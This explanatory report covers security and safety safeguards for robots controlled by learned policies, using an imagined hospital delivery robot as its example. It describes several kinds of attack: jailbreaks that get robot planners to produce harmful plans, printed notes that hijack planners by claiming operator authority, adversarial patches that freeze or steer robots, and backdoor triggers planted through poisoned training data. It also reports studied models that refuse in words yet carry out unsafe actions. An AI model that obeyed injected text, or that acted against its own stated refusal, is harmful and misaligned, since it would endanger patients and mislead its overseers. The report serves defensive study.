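# Defense in depth for robots run by learned policies, and which safeguards must not depend on the model

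## What are the parts of a robot, and where does the learned policy sit?

A robot is a machine that senses its surroundings, computes a response and moves. *SoK* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a review of security and privacy research, distinguishes three generations. Early industrial robots repeated paths that engineers had programmed. The second generation planned its own movements from mathematical models of its body and surroundings, but could not interpret unfamiliar requests. The third uses large trained models to interpret them. Such a robot runs on a *learned policy*, a trained model that turns observations and instructions into robot actions. Because nobody writes out the rules of a learned policy, engineers cannot check it for faults by reading them, and a fault can lead to physical motion.

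*Defense in depth* means using several protective layers, arranged so that the failure of one does not by itself cause harm. The idea is familiar from industrial control systems, which are the computers, networks and controllers that run physical systems such as refineries and power grids. A robot's designers must decide which layers have to keep working when the learned policy fails. That decision depends first on where the policy sits among the robot's other parts.

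The example here is an imaginary hospital robot, a wheeled base with one arm that carries medicine from the pharmacy to the wards. It closely resembles Moxi, a real robot made by the American company Diligent Robotics. Moxi can open doors with its arm, according to The Robot Report. WHYY's *‘I’m mesmerized’: Moxi the ‘cobot’ makes the rounds at Delaware hospital* describes how nurses enter orders on a touchscreen on its chest. Diligent Robotics counted more than 300,000 pharmacy deliveries by July 2025. In August 2026, Diligent Robotics (2026) began rolling out a second version, which draws on five years of operation in over 25 hospitals. The imaginary robot also takes spoken orders, and its faults are invented, not taken from Moxi.

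### From a spoken order to a moving arm

A nurse says, "Bring the antibiotics for room 12 from the pharmacy." Speech recognition turns the sound into text, and the text then passes through a chain of stages. Gong and colleagues separate five of them:

| Stage | What it produces | In the hospital robot |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Observations of the surroundings | The position of the counter, the box and the people nearby |
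| Planning | A list of steps | Drive to the pharmacy, pick up the box for room 12, drive to room 12, hand it over |
| Policy | The next action | Move the gripper four centimetres forward and close it |
| Motion control | Commands that the body can carry out | An angle and a speed for each joint of the arm |
| Execution | Movement | Motor drives set the current in each motor, and the joints turn |

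In their notation, the planner G computes a plan p = G(u, o) from the instruction u and the observations o. The policy Π computes an action a = Π(o, p). The motion controller K turns the action into commands c = K(a, x), where x is the current state of the robot's body. The hardware E carries out the commands, which gives a new state x′ = E(x, c). The cameras then record a changed scene and the loop starts again. A mistake therefore changes what the model receives next, so errors can build up over a long task.

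The stages run at very different speeds. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes three learned levels in the company's humanoid robot. The top level interprets scenes and language slowly, the middle one sends joint targets 200 times a second, and the lowest sends actuator commands 1,000 times a second. If a supervisor took one second to judge a movement, the middle level would send 200 more joint targets in that time. The lowest level, a neural network trained in simulation, replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code for balance and coordination. In a robot of this kind, the learned part extends almost to the motors, so a safeguard outside it has to sit at a still lower level.

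### The parts around that path

In its technical manual, OSHA, the American workplace safety agency, lists four basic components of an industrial robot system: the arm, the control system, the tool at the end of the arm, and the teach pendant, a handheld unit for programming the robot. The hospital robot has more parts, and most of them exchange data with something else.

The robot's *sensors* include cameras, a laser scanner that measures distances, and encoders that report the angle of each joint. *Middleware* is the software that carries messages between programs. A common choice is ROS 2, the second version of the Robot Operating System, in which one program publishes messages on a named topic and other programs subscribe to it. For example, the camera program publishes images, and the base subscribes to speed commands. *Firmware* is software stored in a device's own chips, such as those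 in the arm's controller. One robot may hold firmware from several manufacturers. The early Moxi, for example, combined a mobile base from Fetch Robotics with an arm from Kinova, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Moxi Prototype from Diligent Robotics Starts Helping Out in Hospitals*.

Wireless links connect the hospital robot to the building's network. A porter can use this connection to follow a delivery on a phone app, and the manufacturer's cloud servers use it to collect operating data and send new software and new versions of the model.

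The *safety controller* is the certified part of a robot that monitors limits and stops or slows the machine, separately from normal motion control. On a mobile platform, it typically relies on safety-rated laser scanners. SEW-Eurodrive's *Safety concepts for free-moving mobile systems* explains that these scanners monitor zones around the vehicle so that it can reach a safe state before a collision. Google's learned robot models can also stop a robot when a person comes near, but Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* calls that feature ongoing research, not a guaranteed safety-rated system. The hospital robot needs the scanner however well its model detects people.

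### Four layers and the traffic between them

*From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) arranges these parts in four layers. The scheme resembles the Purdue model, which ranks industrial equipment from sensors and actuators at level 0 to business systems at level 5.

| Layer | In the hospital robot | What passes to and from the layer above |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Physical interaction | Sensors, motors, brakes, battery | Sensor readings go up and motor signals come down, through drivers and internal wiring |
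| 2. System and middleware | Operating system, device drivers, ROS 2 | Observations go up and motion commands come down, as messages on topics |
| 3. Algorithm and decision | Perception, planner or policy, motion control | Operating data go up; model updates and answers from remote services come down, over the network |
| 4. Cloud, edge and data | Training data, update server, fleet records | |

Feng and colleagues treat the boundaries as logical, so they need not match separate components in the robot. The boundaries help trace how a failure spreads, and the survey follows three routes. In the first, a false signal enters through a sensor. Laser light aimed at the hospital robot's scanner makes it detect an obstacle that isn't there, the planner reacts, and the robot brakes hard while carrying a full tray. The second route begins in the middleware, where an intruder's program joins the robot's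 internal network without having to prove its identity and publishes a speed command. In the third, someone adds a corrupted recording to the training data. The next model update carries a hidden behaviour to every robot, and it appears weeks later on a ward.

All three end with a movement in layer 1, but the model is not involved in every case. The intruder's speed command goes straight from layer 2 to the wheels, so even a perfectly trained model would not prevent that movement.

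Feng and colleagues place brakes and emergency-stop circuits in layer 1, which they describe as the last line of defense against physical harm. They also list emergency-stop logic among the control software. A stop button on the robot's body may therefore depend on software that an attacker can change. Feng and colleagues advise building stopping functions that still work when an attacker has compromised the main controller.

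### A planner with fixed skills, or a model that outputs motion

Layer 3 can take two forms. A *planner* is a language or vision-language model that breaks an instruction into steps for other software to carry out, so it covers only the planning stage described above. A *vision-language-action model*, or VLA, takes camera images and an instruction and outputs motion commands itself, so it covers both the planning and policy stages.

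*Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) describes a current planner from Google that calls a robot's existing functions, which developers declare as tools. In one demonstration, the planner made Spot, the four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics, fetch a snack by calling ready-made functions for navigation and arm movement. The model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Google DeepMind, 2026), lists text as the only output. If the hospital robot works this way, its plan is a short list of calls: go to the pharmacy, pick up box 12, go to room 12. Before the robot moves, an ordinary program can compare that list with the pharmacy's order and reject a call to any skill the order does not need.

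A VLA has no such list. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026) specifies text, images and the robot's joint readings as inputs and "robot actions as numerical values" as the output. In between, according to *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026), a visual encoder turns the images into lists of numbers, a language model combines them with the instruction, and an action decoder produces the commands. Formally, the policy is a probability distribution π(a | o, l) over actions a, given the observations o and the instruction l. Developers usually train it by imitation, adjusting the model to make the actions of human demonstrators as probable as possible. Many VLAs output an *action chunk*, a sequence of future actions computed from a single observation, which makes movement smoother, but the model replans less often.

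A program between the VLA and the motors can still check whether a joint would turn too fast or the arm would hit a wall. But the numbers it receives don't identify the box that the arm is reaching for, so it can't check the box against the pharmacy's order. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents*, also conclude that when a model's picture of the world, reasoning and plan can't be inspected, enforcement depends almost entirely on downstream constraints. They propose that future VLAs expose some of this information, such as a measure of uncertainty. *Grounding Generative Planners in Verifiable Logic* (2026) goes further and argues for keeping the planner separate from a logical verifier, because designers can impose formal safety rules at the interface between them.

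A planner has a real but limited advantage. *Fast Plans, Faithful Actions* (2026) studied a robot model in which a planner predicts waypoints and a second network converts them into motion, and found that the two could disagree, so approving the plan does not guarantee that the robot will follow it. The plan may also be unreadable. In Figure's robot, the upper level passes its goals down as internal numerical codes. Even when the plan is readable, a planner may call a VLA as a tool, and a single step such as "pick up the box" can then cover a long stretch of motion that no program can compare with the instruction. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, describes Google's planner coordinating a VLA through tasks that involve several minutes of work and hundreds of decisions.

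It also matters whether the robot's routines stay fixed. *Weights or Skills?* (Jena, Wanaskar and colleagues, 2026) contrasts robots whose competence comes from a trained network with robots that run inspectable programs. Some robots of the second kind now write, store and revise their own skills. If the hospital robot did that, the pick-up routine it runs in June might not be the one an engineer approved in March.

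### Safety, security and alignment

*Safety* is freedom from physical harm, and *security* is resistance to deliberate interference. Engineers traditionally handled them separately, attributing safety problems to random faults and security problems to adversaries. Feng and colleagues argue that the two converge in robots, since a stray reflection and an attacker's laser can produce the same false obstacle and the same collision. The distinction is still useful for design because a security measure, such as a door lock on the pharmacy's server room, can fail while a safety measure, such as a speed limit on the arm, still works, and vice versa.

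*Model alignment* means training and prompting meant to make a model follow its operator's intent and refuse harmful acts. Methods developed for chatbots deal mainly with text, but a harmless sentence can lead to a dangerous movement. The wording of "Put the tray down here" gives no reason to refuse, even if a patient's hand is under the tray. Feng and colleagues therefore advise developers to treat a language model's output as an untrusted suggestion that must pass independent checks before it reaches the actuators.

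Google DeepMind's advice for its VLA is an example of defense in depth. It recommends a reasoning model to check whether an action makes sense, low-level controllers for collision-free motion and balance, and safety mechanisms specific to the hardware. The reasoning model is itself a learned model. If a forged label on a medicine box causes both the VLA and the reasoning model to make an error, one event has defeated two layers, which is called a *common-cause failure*.

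### Four causes of the same bad command

Suppose the hospital robot swings its arm out at full speed in a corridor. The model may have made an error, such as mistaking a shadow for a gap. It may have followed someone else's instruction instead of the operator's, which is *instruction hijacking*. If that instruction is text or a sign placed in the camera's view, such as a note taped beside the lift, the attack is a *physical prompt injection*. Or the model may have a *backdoor*, behaviour planted during training that stays hidden until a chosen trigger appears. Good results in ordinary tests do not rule out a backdoor because, as Liu and colleagues point out, attackers design them to leave normal performance intact.

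Finally, even without an attacker or a malfunction, the model may pursue a goal that its training rewarded but its operators did not want. If the developers had scored it on deliveries per hour, it might have learned to make fast, wide movements because they raised its score.

In each case the motor drives receive the same kind of command. A safeguard that compares the arm's speed with a limit gives the same result whether the model was mistaken, deceived, sabotaged or badly trained. Not needing to identify the cause is a considerable advantage, because even researchers with plenty of time to examine the model find it difficult to tell these causes apart.

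The safeguard's designers still have to consider causes, because an attacker, unlike a random error, can wait for a crowded corridor, try repeatedly and attack the safeguard too. A failure rate measured under ordinary faults is therefore a poor guide to how the same device will perform under attack.

### Four kinds of harm

A safety controller exists to prevent injury and damage, which show up in quantities it can measure, such as speed, force and distance. A robot can also cause harm without moving violently. The hospital robot could drive at walking pace, stop for everyone and still hand the antibiotics for room 12 to the patient in room 14, who is allergic to them. Because the robot stays within every physical limit, catching this mistake requires knowledge of the order.

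An attacker may also want the robot to do nothing. Liu and colleagues review attacks that freeze a VLA's actions and others that make a language-model-controlled robot repeatedly refuse or stop by triggering its safety rules. Adding more reasons to stop, the usual remedy, gives such an attacker more ways to keep medicine from reaching a ward. A robot halted across a doorway can also block a bed.

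The fourth harm is loss of privacy. The hospital robot's cameras and microphones record patients, visitors and the names on medicine boxes, and some of these recordings may be sent to the manufacturer's cloud or used as training data. Gong and colleagues find that earlier reviews focused less on privacy risks than on attacks and defenses. A parked robot with its cameras on still records the ward, so protecting privacy requires limiting what the robot collects, stores and sends.

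## How can a learned policy be made to do the wrong thing?

Attacks on a learned policy are easiest to compare by the access they require. Any visitor can talk to the hospital robot or leave a sheet of paper where its camera will see it. Disturbing its sensors requires equipment. Changing its training data requires being one of the people or companies that build the model or supply its recordings. Each kind of attack exploits a different property of the model, so a defense against one may do nothing against the others.

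Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows about the model. In a *white-box* attack, the attacker has the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and can calculate how a change in the input would change the output. In a *black-box* attack, the attacker sees at most the outputs. Researchers usually report an *attack success rate*, the share of trials in which the attacker gets the intended result. Some researchers count every failed task as a successful attack, which inflates the rate because robots also fail without an attacker.

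### The conversation

A planner receives its standing rules and the user's request as one sequence of text. Training makes it likely to refuse requests that resemble the harmful ones in its training examples, but does not give it a fixed rule. A *jailbreak* is a wording that makes a model comply with a request its training should have made it refuse, often by presenting the request as fiction or role-play.

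RoboPAIR, which Alexander Robey and colleagues published in 2024, generates such wordings automatically. Gong and colleagues credit it with the first jailbreaks of a commercially deployed robot. It worked on robots including Unitree's four-legged Go2 and Clearpath's wheeled Jackal. The attacker needed only a way to send text to the model, without access to its weights. To jailbreak a robot, an attacker must get the model to produce a harmful plan that the robot's software can carry out, not just harmful text. PoEx, another attack from 2024, therefore searches for text to add to the prompt that leads to such plans.

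BadRobot, also from 2024, works by voice alone. Hangtao Zhang and colleagues identified three weaknesses behind it. First, an attacker can jailbreak the planner itself. Second, the system can refuse aloud and still carry out the unsafe action, so a developer who tests by counting spoken refusals may record an unsafe robot as safe. Third, gaps in the model's knowledge of the physical world can turn an innocent instruction into a hazardous movement, even without a jailbreak.

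Later robots refuse some blunt requests. Fast Forward's *Researchers Study the Safety of AI-Powered Robots* describes an experiment with Benben, a four-legged robot. When researchers asked it to carry a bomb to be detonated, it refused, but it complied within two more commands, after they presented the request as part of a film shoot. A single demonstration doesn't establish a success rate, but it shows that one refusal is weak evidence that the robot will refuse the next request.

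Attacks through language also work on VLAs. SABER (2026) changes the sequence of actions a VLA predicts by making small, plausible edits to its instruction. Gong and colleagues distinguish this from a jailbreak because the attack doesn't have to overcome a refusal. It relies on the model's sensitivity to wording, so training the model to refuse harmful requests would not remove the weakness.

### Harmful plans made of harmless steps

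A filter can detect a request for something plainly harmful. Gong and colleagues describe an attack called Blindfold that hides the harm by rewriting a malicious goal as a sequence of actions that each look innocent. It also adds actions as cover and verifies that the robot can carry out the resulting sequence.

Suppose someone wants the hospital robot to block a fire exit. They could tell it to "pick up the crate", "drive to the east door" and "put the crate down", then repeat these steps with more crates. Each step is harmless on its own, but together they block the exit. A filter that judges one step at a time therefore approves them all. A speed limit does not help either, because the robot never has to move fast.

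The layer that checks meaning fails here. To catch the plan, a check would have to determine the combined effect of the steps or compare them with an authorized task.

### Text in the camera's view

Physical prompt injection uses writing placed in a robot's surroundings, so an attacker doesn't need to converse with the robot. It exploits the same ability that lets a robot follow a door sign. When a vision-language model processes an image, any writing in the scene reaches the language model with the rest of the image. The operator's instruction is also text, and nothing inside the model reliably marks which words have authority.

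UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text can hijack AI enabled robots* (2026) describes CHAI, an attack that misleads self-driving cars, robots and drones with text placed on signs, posters or other objects. CHAI uses optimization to choose the wording. A related attack, PI3D, also optimizes the position and angle of the object that carries the text, so that the words stay effective as the camera moves.

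Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026), in *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper*, tested whether plain printed notes could make a model misdirect a robot. They photographed a real robot workspace from above, showing a table with plastic fruit and vegetables and three coloured baskets. Fruit belonged in the blue basket, vegetables in the green one and everything else in the red one. Each model received a photograph and a command, and had to name an item, a basket and the steps for the robot. An attack counted as successful if the model named the item and basket that the note was meant to make it choose.

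The researchers wrote 20 notes and added a harmless one, "Have a nice day!", as a control. They combined these with three commands, three arrangements of the table and three models, and ran every combination ten times, for a total of 5,670 trials. The harmless note never caused a hijack. The other 20 notes caused one in 27.0% of trials on OpenAI's GPT-4o, 29.4% on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% on Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-32B.

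These averages conceal large differences between kinds of note. The ranges below cover the three commands.

| What the note did | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled a basket or a place | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Replaced the sorting rule | 0–20.0% | 0–38.0% | 0–6.0% |
| Contradicted the command | 20.0–40.0% | 22.7–46.7% | 5.3–9.3% |
| Claimed to come from an operator, a system or a safety procedure | 56.7–80.0% | 62.7–80.0% | 6.0–13.3% |

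Notes that claimed authority succeeded most often. One written as an operator's override worked in 80% of trials, averaged over the three models. Since no model can exceed 100%, it must have worked at least about 40% of the time on Qwen3-VL. An attacker needs only one note that works, so Qwen3-VL's 5.0% average understates the risk.

A more detailed command did not protect the closed models. When the operator spelled out the whole sorting rule instead of asking only for a fruit in the blue basket, Gemini's rate rose from 21.3% to 41.2%, and GPT-4o's rose from 19.2% to 31.8%. Notes that replaced the rule had an effect only when the command stated one.

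Samarakoon and colleagues also found that the models' written explanations mentioned the note in 99.9% of the 1,105 successful hijacks, so the models had detected the text. In a typical case, the explanation cited the supposed override as a reason for changing baskets. But the response format put the explanation after the item and basket, so it may partly be a justification for a choice already made. The control note is better evidence that the wording caused the hijacks.

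The study attributes the low attack success rate against Qwen3-VL to the model's inattention to text in the scene, which a more conspicuous note might overcome. The study's figures only partly support this. Qwen3-VL did not mention the note in about 80% of the failed attacks, but in the other 20%, about 345 trials, it mentioned the note and rejected it. The attack succeeded in 90 trials, so when Qwen3-VL's explanation included the note, the model rejected it more often than it followed it.

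The experiment has limits, starting with the fact that no robot arm moved. The models saw still images, whereas a moving robot would see a note from changing angles and might replan several times. An attack succeeded if the model chose the wrong basket for a plastic fruit, so the experiment did not test whether a note could lead to an injury. The ten repetitions used a setting that makes a model's answers nearly identical, so the trials amount to 567 distinct situations. All three models have also fallen behind the frontier, and their rates are not reliable estimates for current models. However, the notes were short sentences that the researchers did not optimize, and a determined attacker could try many more.

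### Images that steer a policy

An *adversarial patch* is a picture, with or without words, whose pixels an attacker has adjusted to change a model's output. A VLA computes its actions from pixel values, and its training covers only a tiny part of all possible images. An attacker can search the rest for a picture that pushes the computed action in a chosen direction.

Han, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, present an attack called DURA that makes patches resembling ordinary pictures. The attacker chooses a target action a*, such as staying still, and looks for the patch p that minimizes

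L(p) = (1/B) Σ d(π(o_b with p, l_b), a*)

Here o_b is one of B camera images, l_b is the instruction paired with it, π is the policy and d measures the distance between actions. Averaging over many images yields one patch that works in many scenes. An image generator guides the search, which keeps the patch natural-looking.

With white-box access, DURA uses the model's weights to calculate how to improve the patch. With black-box access, it tries 2,048 random variations at each step, observes the policy's actions, and moves the patch toward the variations that came closest to the target. A hundred steps take about 205,000 queries. A company that hosts the model might notice that many queries, but nobody limits the queries of an attacker who runs their own copy.

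Han and colleagues tested the patches in LIBERO, a simulated set of manipulation tasks, and counted every uncompleted task as a success for the attacker, including tasks the model would have failed without a patch. OpenVLA, a widely used open model, failed 23.5% of tasks with no patch and 39.5% with a harmless picture in view. It failed 100% with white-box patches and 86.0% with black-box patches. A second black-box result, 79.3%, is labeled "physical" because the researchers made those patches on a version of the model trained with real-world recordings, but they still ran the tests in simulation. Another VLA, π0-FAST, failed every task under both kinds of attack and 20.8% with the harmless picture.

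They then printed a patch and placed it in front of a real Franka arm that was putting bread into a basket. The arm froze while the patch was visible, resumed when the researchers removed it and froze again when they put it back. This shows the effect can survive printing, lighting and a real camera. The demonstration comes without a success rate, so the percentages from simulation can't be assumed to hold for real arms.

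A black-box attacker still needs to be able to query the robot's own model. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) removed that requirement in *One Patch, Many Policies*. They made a patch using the weights of FastWAM, a *world action model* (a policy that uses predictions of how a scene will change), and then used it unchanged against four other policies. The table gives the share of simulated tasks each robot completed. The last column covers two versions of the patch.

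| Policy | No patch | Random patch | Optimized patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| FastWAM, used to make the patch | 95.50% | 62.25% | 32.50–35.25% |
| LaWAM | 99.00% | 92.25% | 36.75–41.75% |
| Cosmos Policy | 98.50% | 86.00% | 38.75–41.25% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.25% | 87.50% | 49.25–50.00% |
| π0 | 93.00% | 76.25% | 24.25–26.00% |

Keeping a robot's weights secret is therefore weak protection if a patch made on a public model also works on that robot. But the transfer was uneven. Cosmos Policy still completed 74–82% of its attempts in one family of tasks, which tests spatial relations.

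The patch's effect depended heavily on its position. The patch, a 25-centimetre square, lay under the object the robot had to handle. With the same patches at three other places on the table, the five policies completed between 50% and 91% of tasks. When the researchers moved the patch under the second object in two-object tasks, the robots completed only 17 of 600 attempts. In 87–90% of the failures, they still handled the first object correctly. An attacker could therefore choose which object the robot would mishandle by choosing where to put the patch. The printed patches also disrupted a real robot.

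An attacker can also target the reasoning that some models write out before acting. According to Gong and colleagues, an attack called TRAP uses printed patches to corrupt that reasoning, which then shapes the action. A second model that checks whether the written plan matches the movement might miss the attack, because the two still agree.

### Sensors and the camera feed

An attack on a sensor falsifies the measurement before the model receives it. The laser aimed at the hospital robot's scanner works this way, and better reasoning would not help unless the robot had another sensor for comparison. *Phantom Menace* (2025) extended such attacks to VLAs, with six on cameras and two on microphones. The experiments ran in simulation and then on real robots, and the damage depended on the task and the model's design.

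Most attacks so far make a robot stop or fail. In *Test-time Adversarial Takeover*, Yin, Chai and colleagues (2026) instead gave a person continuous control. They attacked the *diffusion policy*, which uses the camera image to refine random numbers into a sequence of actions in several steps. They made four image patches, one each for forward, backward, left and right. To make the "left" patch, they adjusted its pixels until the policy's average output over many scenes shifted left. An operator then watched the robot and switched between patches with a keyboard.

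Refining the action in more steps did not cancel the interference. The shift stayed almost the same when the researchers raised the number of steps from 3 to 20. The false information enters through the image features that guide the refinement.

Four operators each made ten attempts at each of four tasks: pushing a block, flying a simulated drone, navigating a simulated building and driving a real iRobot Create 3. They reached their own targets in all 40 attempts at every task. The individual patches were less reliable, and in the simulated building they shifted the action in the intended direction only 66–70% of the time. The operators succeeded because they could see and correct each deviation, which a fixed patch cannot do.

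This attack requires much more access than a printed note does. The attacker needs the policy's weights to prepare the patches and must insert them digitally into the robot's camera feed, where they cover a quarter of the image. Anyone who can do that has already broken into the robot or its video link. The result still matters for the design of safeguards. The policy kept producing smooth, executable movements, so a monitor that looks for jerky or erratic motion could miss the takeover.

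### Training data and weights

An attacker can plant a backdoor by adding training examples in which a rare word or object always accompanies one behaviour. Training adjusts the weights until the model reproduces its examples, including the planted ones, so the model learns that association alongside its normal tasks.

In *MuTRAP* (2025), a paper accepted for the 2026 IROS robotics conference, Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues planted backdoors in planners for household robots. Such robots often share one large language model on a server. Developers adapt it to a particular job with a *soft prompt*, a small set of trained numbers that the system adds to each request. The attacker supplies the soft prompt's training data or takes part in its training, without touching the server's model or the robot's hardware.

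The training goal combines two terms:

minimize E[ℓ(F(P, x), y)] + E[ℓ(F(P, x, τ), y*)]

F is the language model, P the soft prompt, x an ordinary request and y the correct plan. τ is the trigger, y* is the attacker's plan, and ℓ measures how far the model's plan is from the desired one. The left term preserves good plans for ordinary requests, which hides the backdoor. The right term makes the trigger produce the attacker's plan.

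In most experiments, the researchers poisoned a tenth of the data and used two triggers, one of which was the invented word "herical". Across seven language models, the triggers produced every step of the malicious plan in 97.3% to 100% of cases, measured on written plans rather than robot movements. With ordinary requests, the models behaved normally at least 99.4% of the time. In a household simulator, the five poisoned planners tested completed slightly more ordinary tasks on average than their clean counterparts.

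Al Nahian and colleagues also ran a plan on a real UR5e arm mounted on a mobile base. They asked the robot to serve an apple and included the trigger word in the request. The robot fetched the apple, then took a toy knife and moved to cut a toy hand. This shows that a robot can carry out such a plan, but not how often it would.

An attacker may want several triggers so that no single word keeps appearing before an incident. Poorly chosen triggers expose the attack because other words also set off the malicious behaviour. In experiments with ten hand-picked triggers, this happened up to 71.6% of the time. Choosing the triggers by optimization reduced the figure to 2.5%.

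Poisoning also works on a VLA that controls a physical robot. Bühler and Schutera (2026), in *!Imperio, smolVLA*, trained smolVLA, a model used in open-source robotics, on data with three proportions of poisoned samples and tested it on a real pick-and-place task. A few poisoned samples were enough to plant a trigger word that disables the robot. They point out that the open-source robotics community trusts contributed data, so an attacker could share a poisoned dataset. Other attacks distribute a compromised model instead. In BadVLA, for example, the attacker fine-tunes a backdoor into a model and then releases it for others to download.

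Filtering suspicious words or objects would not catch every trigger. In *Silent Sabotage*, Yang (2026) used a rare sequence of the robot's own past actions as the trigger. The attacker plants the backdoor by altering the instructions given to the language model that controls the robot, so the model's weights can remain unmodified. In simulations with various robots and models, the sequence almost always made the robot stop completely or collide. On the hospital robot, the trigger might be an unusual series of turns, with nothing suspicious in the camera images or speech at that moment.

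### What has to happen at the robot

Preparing an attack can take far more access than carrying it out. Making an adversarial patch may require a model's weights and hours of computing, but the weights can come from a public model. The attacker then needs to bring only a printed sheet to the ward. A backdoor may arrive months before the attack, in a dataset or model that the developer deliberately installs, and be triggered later by a spoken word. Jailbreaks and handwritten notes need little preparation.

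Most of these routes therefore require no access to the robot's network or software, unlike a takeover through a wireless link or a cloud account. The main exceptions are steering through the camera feed and altering the controller's instructions. In the other cases, the passwords, firewall and encrypted connections can all work as designed and still not stop the attack, because it comes through a microphone, a camera or an approved update, which the robot needs to do its job.

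## How far can safeguards that use a model be trusted?

A learned policy receives a printed note or a misleading request as ordinary input, so many developers try to guard against both with more machine learning. They train the model to refuse, add warnings to its prompt, retrain it on attacks or have a second model review its plans. In each case, a trained model decides whether the robot goes ahead. Such a safeguard can consider what an action means, which a speed limit cannot, but it can also make the same kinds of mistakes as the policy it protects.

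### What only a model can recognise

*PROTEA* (Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026) describes a household robot whose plan hides three harmful steps among many ordinary ones. The robot pours bleach into a cup, moves the cup to a table and later serves coffee in it. It can do all of this without moving fast or hitting anything. To catch the danger, a safeguard has to identify the bleach, take into account that people drink from cups and track which cup the bleach went into. An engineer could write a rule about bleach and cups, but it would miss another plan in the paper's tests, in which the robot puts detergent in a coffee machine.

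Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* that a filter for physical limits cannot infer the danger of handing someone a knife. They still oppose relying on training alone, because it puts no barrier between a wrong decision and the motors. Real-world training data also rarely contain the catastrophic failures that matter most.

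Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmarks measure this kind of common sense. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar et al., 2025) introduced the original version, with 500,000 situations and 3 million instructions generated from real scenes and hospital injury reports. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov et al., 2025) introduced ASIMOV-2.0, which tests, for example, whether a model knows not to hand hot coffee to a child. One item, reproduced in *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), is a real report of a three-year-old boy who had a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth.

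Jindal and colleagues found that models performed differently on text than on images and video, and had trouble respecting the limits of a particular robot body. Small models and models with little time to compute usually did worse, which matters for a robot that must act quickly. According to *ARC* (2026), a proposal for certifying robots, every leading model of 2025 violated at least 30% of the constraints when it had to combine the robot's limits, physics and images.

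Google's models have improved since then. Hansen and Xu report that Gemini Robotics ER 2 outperforms its predecessor and other leading models at following safety instructions and detecting people. The model stopped a humanoid when a person was nearby, then resumed work on its own once the area was clear. Parada introduced another benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, which includes tests of whether a planner refuses unsafe tool calls and asks for human help when uncertain.

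### A refusal in words does not stop the arm

A robot can refuse a request aloud and still carry it out because its planner often produces a spoken reply and a separate list of robot functions, and only the list moves the robot. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) exploited this mismatch in *BadRobot*, raising the share of harmful requests that led to a malicious action from 24% to 54% on GPT-4o and from 25% to 66% on GPT-4 Turbo. They suggest that the mismatch arises because safety training contains far more ordinary language than code-like commands.

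Another check compares the meaning of the model's reply with that of its actions. On Llava-1.5, a small open model, it cut the success rate of the mismatch attack from 36% to 21%. It barely helped against harmful requests reworded to sound innocent, whose success rate fell from 60% to 58%, because the reply and the actions agree in those cases.

Those models are old, but the gap between words and actions persists in current ones. Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026), in *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, gave seven models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, five unsafe tasks. The robot was to stab a doll, put a can of compressed air on a burner, push a screwdriver into a toaster, drop a power bank into water, or pour ammonia and bleach into one cup. The researchers kept the tasks the same and changed only what the model had to produce. These are the results from text and simulation:

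| What the model had to produce | Share refused |
|---|---|
| Instructions for a user, in text | 73% |
| Its own plan as the robot's controller, in text | 84% |
| A program for the robot | 25% |
| Gripper positions, from camera images | 19% |
| Gripper positions, with a list naming the objects | 18% |
| Joint angles, from camera images | 19% |

With the objects named, the models refused to put the can on the burner in 51 of 70 text plans but never when they controlled the gripper, so missing information does not explain the drop in refusals. On a real two-armed robot, six of the models refused in 18% of 612 trials with gripper control. Three of them also controlled the joints directly and refused in 41% of those 252 trials. GPT-5.6 Sol refused every request in text but none on the real robot.

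Recognising a hazard often did not stop a model from acting. In 21 of 22 pouring trials with gripper control, Claude Fable 5.1 read the labels on both bottles, and in 18 of those 21 it tried to pour anyway. Models also seldom stopped once they had started, with only 12 of 214 safety refusals coming during a task. In 11 of those 12, the evidence of a hazard was already legible in the first image.

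Sun and colleagues used one wording per task and small groups of trials, so the exact percentages may not hold elsewhere. They also note that models may refuse more often when they recognise a test, which would make refusal rates in real use even lower. *Lost Between Mind, Model Collaboration, and Motion* (2026) describes a related mismatch between words and actions in commercial robots, which sometimes moved when the user had not asked for any action.

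The same results give some support for using a second model to review plans. The models' text descriptions of a plan reflected more knowledge of the hazards than their control of the robot did, so a second model that reads the plan as text might flag a hazard that the acting model does not. This experiment did not include such a reviewer.

### Warnings, second looks and masked text

Samarakoon and colleagues used printed notes to redirect a sorting robot's planner, and tested three defenses against all 20 notes. In the *defensive prompt*, they told the model to ignore instructions written in the scene. In *two-stage verification*, the same model received the image, the command and the proposed plan in a separate call, and could correct the plan. *Text masking* detected writing in the image and covered it with a plain colour before the planner received the image.

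The table gives the attack success rate, with the reduction in brackets.

| Defense | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0% | 29.4% | 5.0% |
| Defensive prompt | 6.7% (75.3%) | 0.3% (98.9%) | 0% (100%) |
| Two-stage verification | 4.1% (85.0%) | 2.9% (90.2%) | 0% (100%) |
| Text masking | 0% (100%) | 0% (100%) | 0% (100%) |

The prompt and the verification step leave the note in the image and rely on a model not to obey it. When the command spelled out the sorting rule, GPT-4o obeyed two of the notes in every trial despite the warning: one that said the blue basket was disabled and one that forbade its use. An attacker who knew this would use only those notes, and the 75% average would then be no protection.

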